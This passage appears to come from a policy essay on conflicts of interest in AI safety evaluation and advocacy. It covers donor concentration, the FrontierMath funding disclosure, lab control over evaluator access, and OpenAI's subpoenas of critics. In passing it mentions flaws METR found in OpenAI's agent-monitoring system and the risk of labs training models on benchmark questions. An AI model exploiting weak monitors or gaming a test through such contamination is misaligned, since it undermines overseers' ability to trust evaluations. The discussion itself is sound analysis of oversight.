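| A few large donors | Staff avoid subjects or conclusions the donors would dislike | Each donor's share of income, and what happened to grantees who disagreed |
| Payment from labs | Easier tests, or bad results published late | The contracts, and results from unpaid evaluators on the same model |
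| Access to models on a lab's terms | Milder criticism, so that the lab offers access again | The access agreement, and a count of what the lab removed |
| Staff who come from labs or hope to join one | Shared assumptions, or reluctance to offend a future employer | Where the people behind a report worked before and after it |
| Donors who hold shares in labs | A finding that hurts a lab also shrinks the donor's fortune | The donors' holdings, and their grants after critical findings |

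### One donor's share

The largest donor in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of the money it distributes comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, puts its giving to AI safety at $400 million in 2025, about 72% of the total for all the funders listed. The forecast for 2026 is $1 billion, or 56% of the total. These figures are rough guesses that count some grants twice, but Coefficient Giving would still be the largest donor after any plausible correction.

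Coefficient Giving agrees that this is a problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it said that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it asked others to correct its blind spots. It also named Epoch AI, CSET and RAND among its grantees, so one donor has supported several of the organisations with the best record of influencing policy.

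Epoch AI is the research organisation that most visibly relies on Coefficient Giving. Its page *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million of the $50 million (96%) in donations with stated amounts. Nearly half of that came in a single grant in October 2026. The list excludes Epoch's income from contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is somewhat lower.

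Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, writes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) that he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He does not say whether any of them worked on AI, and he acknowledges that he runs an advisory firm and a fund that would gain if donors spread their money around. He also gives reasons to prefer a dominant donor. One is that, with many independent funders, a harmful project can get funded if only the most optimistic of them supports it.

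A donor can also decide which organisations exist. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, Coefficient Giving's staff describe finding a gap in the field, recruiting a founder to fill it and helping the project start. They wanted, for example, more specialised auditors and a credible scorecard of AI companies. Even if the people running such a project report their results honestly, the donor will have chosen the question. A donor's choices can also leave gaps unfilled. Coefficient Giving says some conservative groups could do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures, and few other donors can replace it. That makes it harder to build research organisations that Republicans trust.

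All of this is evidence of dependence. None of it shows that a grantee changed a result.

### The FrontierMath disclosure

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of them, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Readers then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch had acknowledged the company's support in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper. According to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems still did not know about the funding after the o3 announcement.

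In January 2025 Epoch explained the terms of its FrontierMath contract with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still finishing. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

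Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the FrontierMath problems. A commenter on the post that raised the matter, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, replied that OpenAI would face more legal risk for breaking a written promise than a verbal one. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

The holdout set offers a rough check on whether a model was trained on the benchmark's solutions. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If the 50 holdout problems are equally hard, chance alone could make its score on them differ by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Only a holdout score below about 12% would then be good evidence that the model had been trained on the other solutions, so the check would miss a small advantage from training.

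The late disclosure was harmful whether or not OpenAI misused the problems. For a time, people who saw the record score assumed the company had no connection to the test, so they could not take that connection into account when judging the result.

Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start. Its funding page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including an audit of FrontierMath's data that OpenAI commissioned in 2026. Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It does not lobby or recommend policies. It invests some of its money in AI and chip companies so that it will have more to spend if AI becomes very important.

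One recent result suggests that clients don't dictate Epoch's conclusions. Its June 2026 review put Anthropic's Mythos further ahead of the trend than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the page lists several projects for OpenAI and only one small project for Anthropic. A single case is weak evidence of independence, but results that disappoint a paying client are the right kind of evidence to look for.

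### Tests that need a lab's permission

METR has stricter funding rules. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from frontier labs' employees or at their direction. The rule on employee donations used to be looser. Writing as METR's head in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

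But METR still needs the labs' models. Companies give it free use of them for evaluations and for its ordinary research and engineering, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and look at unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. Readers of that version cannot tell whether a company withheld something because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing. If METR published the number and type of passages each company removed, readers could at least see how much was missing.

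Confidentiality also limits how far METR's staff can check each other's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model. Labs would probably not share such models without this secrecy, but it leaves few colleagues able to question the team's judgement.

Access has not stopped METR from publishing the flaws it found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, as Claims Journal reported. The larger problem may be missing tests. A lab that expects a very bad result can decline to take part, so published evaluations tend to cover companies and models that are less likely to do badly. METR is careful not to overstate its role, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that the organisation has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or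 provides "meaningful oversight".

Evaluators also compete with labs for staff. Barnes says METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a frontier lab, while AI companies' pay is rising steeply. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned by helping to build one. OpenAI alumni founded AVERI, an institute that develops standards for auditing AI, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. People also move into labs. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, a training programme for safety researchers whose alumni include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A researcher who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to avoid criticising it. An author's career history is a reason to read a report closely but not to dismiss it, because former employees can also be harsh critics, as Daniel Kokotajlo was after leaving OpenAI.

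### Grants from labs and their shareholders

Some labs pay outsiders to study policy. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI systems should behave. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program, which began in June 2025, funds research on how AI affects work and the economy. Even if a company doesn't interfere with the results, it can influence the field by choosing which topics to fund. Economists will study job losses if a lab offers money for that, but those who want to study the lab's own market power will have to find another sponsor.

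Much larger sums may soon come from people and foundations that own shares in labs. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the funder bulletin forecasts that it will give about $250 million in 2026. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the company's November share offering price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The money will go to many causes besides AI.

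At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Pollard reports, 5% of Anthropic is worth about $75 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the fund $7.5 billion, more than seven times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI this year. One critical report seldom moves a share price that far, but a campaign for strict regulation might, and grantees who took part would have helped to shrink the fund that supports them. Donors can remove this conflict of interest by selling their lab shares before making grants, and outsiders can check whether they have done so if the donors publish their holdings.

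METR's ban on donations from lab employees partly addresses the problem of taking money from people with ties to the labs it studies. As worded, the ban would not cover a founder who had left a lab. METR also accepts money from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, and outsiders may not be able to trace each donor to them. Coefficient Giving's money has a similar problem, because its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A research organisation that tries to rely less on Coefficient Giving may find that most new donors made their money at the labs it studies.

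### Industry money in universities

In most of Wei's interviews, experts named academic capture as a channel of industry influence, even though universities have other income and their professors have secure jobs. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how far industry money reaches into universities. They listed 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and searched their published CVs for awards or grants from 14 technology companies. They also recorded whether a company had paid for any of a professor's graduate training or ever employed them.

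| Professors | Direct funding from large technology firms | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages cover only professors whose CVs had enough information. The direct funding figure therefore excludes 118 of the 267 professors. If none of those 118 had received direct funding, the share for all professors would be 29%. The second column includes anyone who once had an internship or a student fellowship, which is a weak tie.

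Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies to the tobacco industry, which funded scientists partly to distract attention from smoking. There is no sign in their figures that technology companies single out ethics researchers. Among professors who work on any kind of AI, 48 of 83 (58%) had direct funding from the companies, the same share as among ethics researchers. The companies may just be paying for AI research. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent, and that researchers learned the tobacco companies' motives only because lawsuits exposed internal documents. They believe the money distorts research whatever the intent, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

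*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, checking each author for recent funding from, employment at or joint work with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed one. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules covered. The count is broad, since a paper about Twitter could be included because one co-author had once published with a Microsoft employee.

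Papers with ties to the companies were unusually common in research on why people share false news. They were scarce in research on how the platforms work, which is more likely to reveal harm that a company caused. Papers with ties also drew about twice as much attention on average, and policy documents cited them more often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not know whether the companies changed scientists' interests or chose scientists whose interests already suited them. Either way, policymakers have more research on users' mistakes than on the product.

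Neither study tested whether company money changes the answer to a given question. In fields such as nutrition and drug research, reviews comparing sponsored and independent studies have found that sponsored ones favour the sponsor more often. An equivalent test for AI would have paid and unpaid evaluators test the same model by the same method. Until somebody does that, the evidence gives more reason to be suspicious of which questions academics and evaluators ask than of the answers they report.

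### Is it a network?

Critics of AI safety research make the broader charge that its organisations are a coordinated network with ties to the labs. Senator Cruz made a version of this charge when he attacked RAND's part in the 2023 executive order. The facts behind it are mostly public. Many of the organisations have the same main donor, which also recruits founders and trains staff for the field. In its own article, the donor writes of building "a more effective coalition behind AI safety and security". Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the most neglected dangers.

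However, members of the network turned on Anthropic just before its stock market listing, which they would probably not have done if the network served the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. One protester had quit the company's research staff in September. Safety advocates had also attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak.

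As with CSET's staff, donors may simply have backed people who already agreed with them. That would be a fair answer to the accusation that donors dictate conclusions, but it would also mean that the field selects for a common view. An organisation can be independent of every lab and still share its donor's assumptions about which dangers matter.

Shared assumptions affect how much weight a second opinion deserves. In the earlier example, one warning from a neutral source raises a policymaker's estimate of the danger from 20% to 69%. If a second source of the same quality independently gives the same warning, the estimate should rise to 95%. If the second source only repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 69%. If the second source follows the first half of the time and judges for itself otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 80%. Reports by five grantees of one foundation may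 therefore be much weaker evidence than five independent findings, even if every author is sincere. A policymaker can ask whether the reports used different data and methods, and whether anyone outside the field got the same result.

### Comparing the safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and it would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute. But voluntary disclosure is unreliable, as the social media papers show, and disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Abdalla and Abdalla would rather cut or severely limit financial relationships between companies and academics, but they concede that critical research is almost impossible unless companies grant access to their secret systems.

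Mixed funding protects an organisation against the loss of any one donor. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. Coefficient Giving says that, under this target, each dollar a grantee raises elsewhere can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more, so Good Ventures' share may stay close to half. Other donors may also be following Coefficient Giving's advice. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million that year, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures.

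A legal right of access takes away a lab's power to refuse evaluators, which money cannot do. The Illinois law gives auditors that right, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so auditors will depend on companies for fees instead of access. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that labs pay into a common fund instead, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Evaluators would then depend less on any one lab, but they would still depend on the industry unless somebody else, such as a regulator, decided who got the money. The Forum's own guidance, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate".

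Evaluators who test a model over the internet normally have to send their questions to the lab, which could train later models on them. Engineers are working on ways to prevent this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 test in which AVERI gave Google's Gemini prompts that Google could not see. AVERI did not receive the model's weights, and special hardware provided evidence of which software was running. The evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process. The method would not have helped with FrontierMath, because OpenAI owned the questions.

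Public testing bodies don't need donors or fees. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, which has enough standing to test Mythos early and also helps to fund METR. But labs can generally still choose whether to give it access, and governments have interests of their own. The network of such bodies, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, has dropped "Safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says that shared ways of understanding AI are needed to "build trust and support confident adoption". A government that hopes AI will make its economy grow may not welcome a result that frightens customers. It would find such a result harder to suppress if another country's institute, or an evaluator with private donors, had the right to test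 the same model and publish first.

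## Does open advocacy cost a research organisation its credibility?

A research organisation that doesn't depend on any lab or single donor may still lose policymakers' trust if it campaigns for a law, because legislators who oppose the law may then discount its findings too. But if it only publishes, nobody may act on its work. People in AI policy disagree about which risk is greater.

### Pielke's case for separate roles

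In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke argued for keeping the roles of honest broker and issue advocate separate. An issue advocate might tell Congress to require audits of frontier models, while an honest broker would present audits alongside licensing, liability and doing nothing.

Pielke regards open advocacy as a normal part of democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as if it followed from the science. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Whether the government should ban the model also depends on how much people value its benefits and how much risk they will accept. Saying that the science requires a ban hides those judgements. Opponents who would have disputed the values then have a reason to attack the science, and each party ends up with its own experts.

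Facts can settle some disputes. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so they mainly need to know where it is heading. But people want different things from abortion law, and no study can make them agree. Pielke thinks the choice between brokering and advocacy matters most when values conflict or the facts are uncertain, and both conditions are common in AI policy.

Brokering, or setting out policy options without recommending one, suits institutions better than individuals because a panel whose members disagree is less likely to leave out an option. The International AI Safety Report, for example, makes no policy recommendations. The UN's climate panel has a similar rule, but a Massey University blog points out that when scientists stay out of advocacy, interest groups with weaker evidence take their place.

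### The case for more advocates

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington. In a series of posts that he summarises in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he argued that good policy ideas have almost no chance unless somebody promotes them to politicians. He estimated that about three people were researching American AI governance for every one advocating for it, and thought the ratio should be reversed.

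Green-Lowe got his figures from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates, and he divided managers and support staff between the two. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. He left out civil servants, technical safety researchers, people who opposed any regulation, Epoch AI's 22 staff and the ten at CAIP. Adding Epoch's staff as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0, while adding CAIP's as advocates would lower it to 3.1. The classifications were his own quick judgements, and he did not publish the list of names.

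He treats the field's impact as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If each grew in proportion to the staff working on it, an even split of the same 258 people would achieve 48% more than the split he found. But a good paper remains useful for years, while advocates have to start again with each new Congress, which is a reason to hire more advocates. Bad advocacy can also do harm, in which case more of it would make things worse.

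Readers of the series warned that advocacy could do harm. One argued that safety advocates had worked with the Biden administration, and that its adoption of some of their ideas was enough to turn Republicans against them. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe replied that Republican opposition was weak, and that advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties instead of supporting an executive order. The reader still thought the order had been worthwhile because it drew attention to safety tests. Green-Lowe's approach would be hard to carry out, since finding sponsors from both parties may take several sessions of Congress.

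Green-Lowe also criticised how researchers spend their time, writing in reply to critics that many people propose ideas but nobody systematically compares them, chooses a few and turns those into bills. That fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, in which legislators most need help with work they lack the staff to do. However, METR's safety policies and CSET's chip controls both reached government without a large public campaign. Their researchers had made specific proposals and knew people who could carry them out, so usable research may be as scarce as advocates.

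The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, took up the argument in the 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, and proposed at least one advocate for every researcher. A professional advocate who agreed with most of the post replied that advocates still need research on their audiences, because some messages put people off. Green-Lowe and the head of CeSIA both argued for more funding for the kind of work their own organisations did. CeSIA's head acknowledged this conflict of interest and told readers to "discount accordingly".

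### Experiments on scientists who take sides

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy damages a scientist's credibility. They showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, ranging from a report of new evidence to a call for a specific policy. One of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?*

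Five of the six versions did no detectable harm to Wilson's or his colleagues' credibility, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. He lost credibility when he called for more nuclear power plants, but not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Readers evidently cared more about which policy he supported than whether he supported one. An AI evaluator might likewise lose little credibility by backing incident reporting and much more by backing a ban on new models.

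The experiment could have missed small losses of credibility. With about 200 people reading each version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.28 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers vary), and less chance of detecting a smaller one. It also tested only one post by one person, whereas an organisation may campaign for years. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who welcomed the study, warned colleagues not to mistake it for a "green light" to say anything they liked.

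Endorsing a candidate did far more damage. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared how much each group trusted *Nature* and American scientists in general.

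| Change in trust after reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (could be chance) |

A fall of 0.85 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 20th percentile. On these figures, the news would raise average trust in *Nature*'s knowledge only in an audience that was at least 89% Biden supporters. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 37% of those in the control group. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of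 the candidates.

Zhang thinks the two experiments fit Donner's scale of advocacy, on which the risk grows as scientists move from describing facts to supporting policies to telling people how to vote. But Kotcher's experiment was smaller, and would probably have missed a loss of trust in scientists generally as small as the one Zhang found. Policy advocacy may therefore cause a similarly small loss of trust that nobody has measured.

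Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure *Nature* had made one. If this holds for AI policy, an evaluator known for neutrality would lose more trust by backing a bill than a group that has always campaigned, though it would also start with more.

Neither experiment included legislators or was about AI. Legislators and their aides deal with the same organisations repeatedly, so they can judge them on more than one post or editorial. They also have stronger party loyalties than most voters, which could make them less forgiving of advocacy. The closest evidence is Camp and colleagues' experiment, in which a legislature's own staffer persuaded members and a campaigning veteran did not. But that experiment did not test the same source before and after it took a side. Researchers could do so by emailing the same AI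 findings to many legislative offices and telling a random half that the sender also supports a bill.

### What American charities may do

Most American research organisations are charities, and US law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates. They therefore cannot lawfully endorse a presidential candidate, as *Nature*, a British journal with a commercial publisher, did when it backed Joe Biden in 2020. Charities can support a bill, within limits.

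Charities can opt into a limit on lobbying spending that is proportionally tightest for the largest ones. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of a charity's budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. It reaches its $1 million maximum at a budget of $17 million, so an organisation that spends $50 million a year can spend at most 2% of that on lobbying. Only a quarter of the allowance can go towards urging the public to contact legislators. Charities that do not opt in must not let lobbying become a "substantial part" of their work, which the law does not define in dollars.

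These limits apply only to lobbying on legislation. A charity can comment on an agency's draft rule or advise the White House on an executive order without using any of its allowance, so RAND's help with Biden's order would not have counted towards the limit. The law makes it easier for a research organisation to influence the executive branch than to influence Congress.

An organisation that wants to lobby more can set up a sister body without charitable status. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, has done this with its Action Fund, which co-sponsored the California bill SB 1047 in 2024. The two bodies must keep separate accounts but can share a name and leaders. This protects the charity's tax status, but a legislator who dislikes the bill has no reason to treat the two bodies as unrelated.

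### Three organisations that chose differently

Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, so readers of its Mythos review did not have to wonder whether the findings were meant to support a particular bill. The drawback is that Epoch leaves others to decide what its figures imply, including people who may misuse them.

CAIP, by contrast, advocated openly. It wrote model legislation, took it to congressional offices and asked members to pass it. CAIP lost its institutional funding in 2025, and Green-Lowe says donors told him that other groups were more cost-effective but would not explain how they had measured this. The donors may have disliked open advocacy or just CAIP's version of it, and their decision is not evidence of what congressional offices thought of the group.

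CeSIA tried to keep its standing as a research body while pressing officials to take catastrophic risks seriously. Its head believes international institutions invite it to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they do not see it as a campaign group. CeSIA removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more established, which he now thinks was a mistake. He says nearly all the think tanks that discuss catastrophic risks freely with him in private obscure their message in public.

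This caution is an unusual form of the problem Pielke describes. Stealth advocates present their preferences as if they followed from the facts, but these organisations withhold the facts they consider most important so that officials will listen to their recommendations. Officials who later discover the real concern may feel misled, and those who never learn of it may abandon a recommendation when it becomes inconvenient because they do not know its purpose.

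Joint letters spread the risk of speaking out across everyone who signs. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so nobody could single out one signatory as an extremist. The statement proposed no policy, which helped people who disagreed about regulation to sign. Later, about ten groups did not even name a specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation, for fear that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it and sent its own submission.

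Organisations can also divide the work, so that one studies AI and another campaigns with the results. CeSIA's head notes that mature policy fields have both insiders and outsiders. This division works if the researchers would publish a result that hurt the campaign, and if policymakers believe they would. AI organisations have trouble proving that they would because so many of them share a donor.

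### The subpoenas from OpenAI

Campaigners can face problems unrelated to their credibility. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California frontier AI bill that the legislature was still debating. It had also criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure and filed a brief backing some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against the company. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Calvin went public about the subpoena in October, after the governor had signed the bill.

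OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. Field (2025) noted in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the Midas Project had produced a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Johnston says neither he nor the Midas Project had any part in the Musk case.

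Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind its critics. He argued that Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funders, and that anyone who joins a lawsuit can expect a subpoena. He added that lawyers often use deputies to deliver documents and that this deputy had phoned ahead. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other standards. In its letter to the governor, OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European agreements. Calvin thought this could have exempted the largest developers.

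Kwon published OpenAI's list of requests to Encode, and the blogger thezvi reproduced it with hostile commentary in *OpenAI #15*. Five of the nine requests concerned links to Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, and one concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three covered all of Encode's funding sources, every document about OpenAI's governance, and every document about SB 53, whether or not Musk was involved. Kwon replied that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower list.

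His explanation accounts for the questions about Musk better than for the request about SB 53. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin says OpenAI never responded. If so, the broad wording may have been only a lawyer's opening position, or the company may have wanted to frighten its critics and didn't need the documents. Some OpenAI staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

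The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but they hurt the groups that received them. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his professional life, and he kept quiet for weeks so that the dispute would not distract from the bill. Johnston said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. To comply, he would have had to tell OpenAI which journalists, congressional offices and former employees had spoken to him. Sources may avoid an organisation that might have to name them, and research organisations need confidential sources as much as campaign groups do.

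Keeping to research might not have protected these groups, since the Midas Project's best-known work was a report. Publishing their full donor lists would have answered part of OpenAI's stated concern, but could have exposed the donors to similar demands. The OpenAI Foundation, which may become a large funder of AI safety, shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Groups that hope for its grants now have another reason not to criticise OpenAI.

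## Can a lab build frontier AI and press credibly for restraint?

A research organisation that campaigns for a law may lose the trust of legislators who oppose it. A frontier lab that campaigns for restraint has a further difficulty, because it builds the technology it calls dangerous and may earn more by building it faster. Most of the evidence on whether a lab can build frontier AI and campaign credibly for restraint concerns Anthropic, which, as Gold notes, people have long seen as the frontier lab that promotes safety.

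### The seat at the table

For years Anthropic has argued that leading in AI gets a company a seat at the table in Washington, where it can press for policies that match the risks, according to Hashim. The argument has four premises:

1. A lab that builds frontier models gets access to policymakers that it would not otherwise have.
2. Access lets the lab influence what policymakers decide.
3. The lab will use its influence for safety, even at the expense of its own business.
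4. The safety gained outweighs the harm the lab does by speeding up the competition.

The conclusion holds only if all four claims are true. If each of the first three has a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only 34%. Yet the lab adds to the competition as soon as it starts building frontier models, whether or not its meetings in Washington lead to anything.

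Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports the claim that building frontier models helps a lab gain access to officials. Its Mythos model helped Dario Amodei, the chief executive, get a meeting with the White House chief of staff at a time when the president had told agencies to drop the company's products. But METR, CSET and RAND all reached senior officials without a model to sell. A lab may not need to be the leader either. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that his strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

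It is harder to show that access brings influence. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. Although the heads of three leading labs had asked for roughly the same thing, President Trump rejected it two days later, calling the premise a "sick conspiracy" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

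Anthropic may have had more success with a narrower idea, Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work inside the labs. On 29 September, the White House accord called for outside evaluators across the industry. Amodei's essay could have contributed to that, but so could the summer's AI safety failures.

Whether a lab will use its influence for safety depends on what it asks for, and in Anthropic's case the best evidence is its draft federal bill. The least certain part of the argument is whether the gains outweigh the harms. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" because a lab at the front "also accelerates the field". He thinks the gains are larger, and he includes those made outside Washington through what he calls a race to the top, in which a lab shows that a safety practice is possible and competitors copy it.

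Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain that to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice, though he offers no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may overstate how much a practice mattered to them.

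The spread of frontier safety frameworks is better evidence for a race to the top, since Anthropic published the first and its main competitors followed. But Mowshowitz thinks even the highest standard is still far too low. If he is right, copying it does little to make up for a faster race to build superintelligence. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. In October Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, advised people who put safety first to leave frontier companies, so he evidently doubts that they do more good inside.

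### Four roles in one company

Anton Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* (2025) that even a sincere lab may undermine itself by trying to do too much. Leicht wrote after three events had brought Anthropic criticism in quick succession: the company had backed a California transparency law, its co-founder Jack Clark had described a strategy of using transparency to support further policy requests, and it had published its report on AI-run cyber-espionage.

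Leicht thinks well-meaning people made each of these decisions on its merits. His concern is that they belong to different roles:

| Role | What it requires | How it conflicts with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Models good enough to keep the company relevant | Publishing research can reveal methods and markets to competitors |
| Neutral authority | Findings that people on all sides accept | Opponents suspect findings that support the company's policies |
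| Policy advocate | Support for particular laws | An industry endorsement counts for less from a company far from the rest of the industry |
| Political outsider | Distance from the Trump administration | Officials can withhold favours and dismiss the company's advice as partisan |

Leicht most values a lab's role as a neutral authority. Only a frontier lab sees how people use its models and what its unreleased models can do, so it may be the only body able to report a near-miss that deserves a response. A lab that also wants a law has an incentive to release its most worrying findings. Sceptics know this and discount what it publishes, which gives the lab a reason to publish something more alarming.

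Suppose a finding deserves a 4 on a ten-point scale of alarm, but sceptics take 2 points off anything Anthropic publishes. If the company reports the finding plainly, they will treat it as a 2. If it leads instead with a finding that looks like a 6, they will arrive at 4, the right level. But they will also have noticed that Anthropic chose its most frightening material, and next time they may take off 4 points, even if the company never lied.

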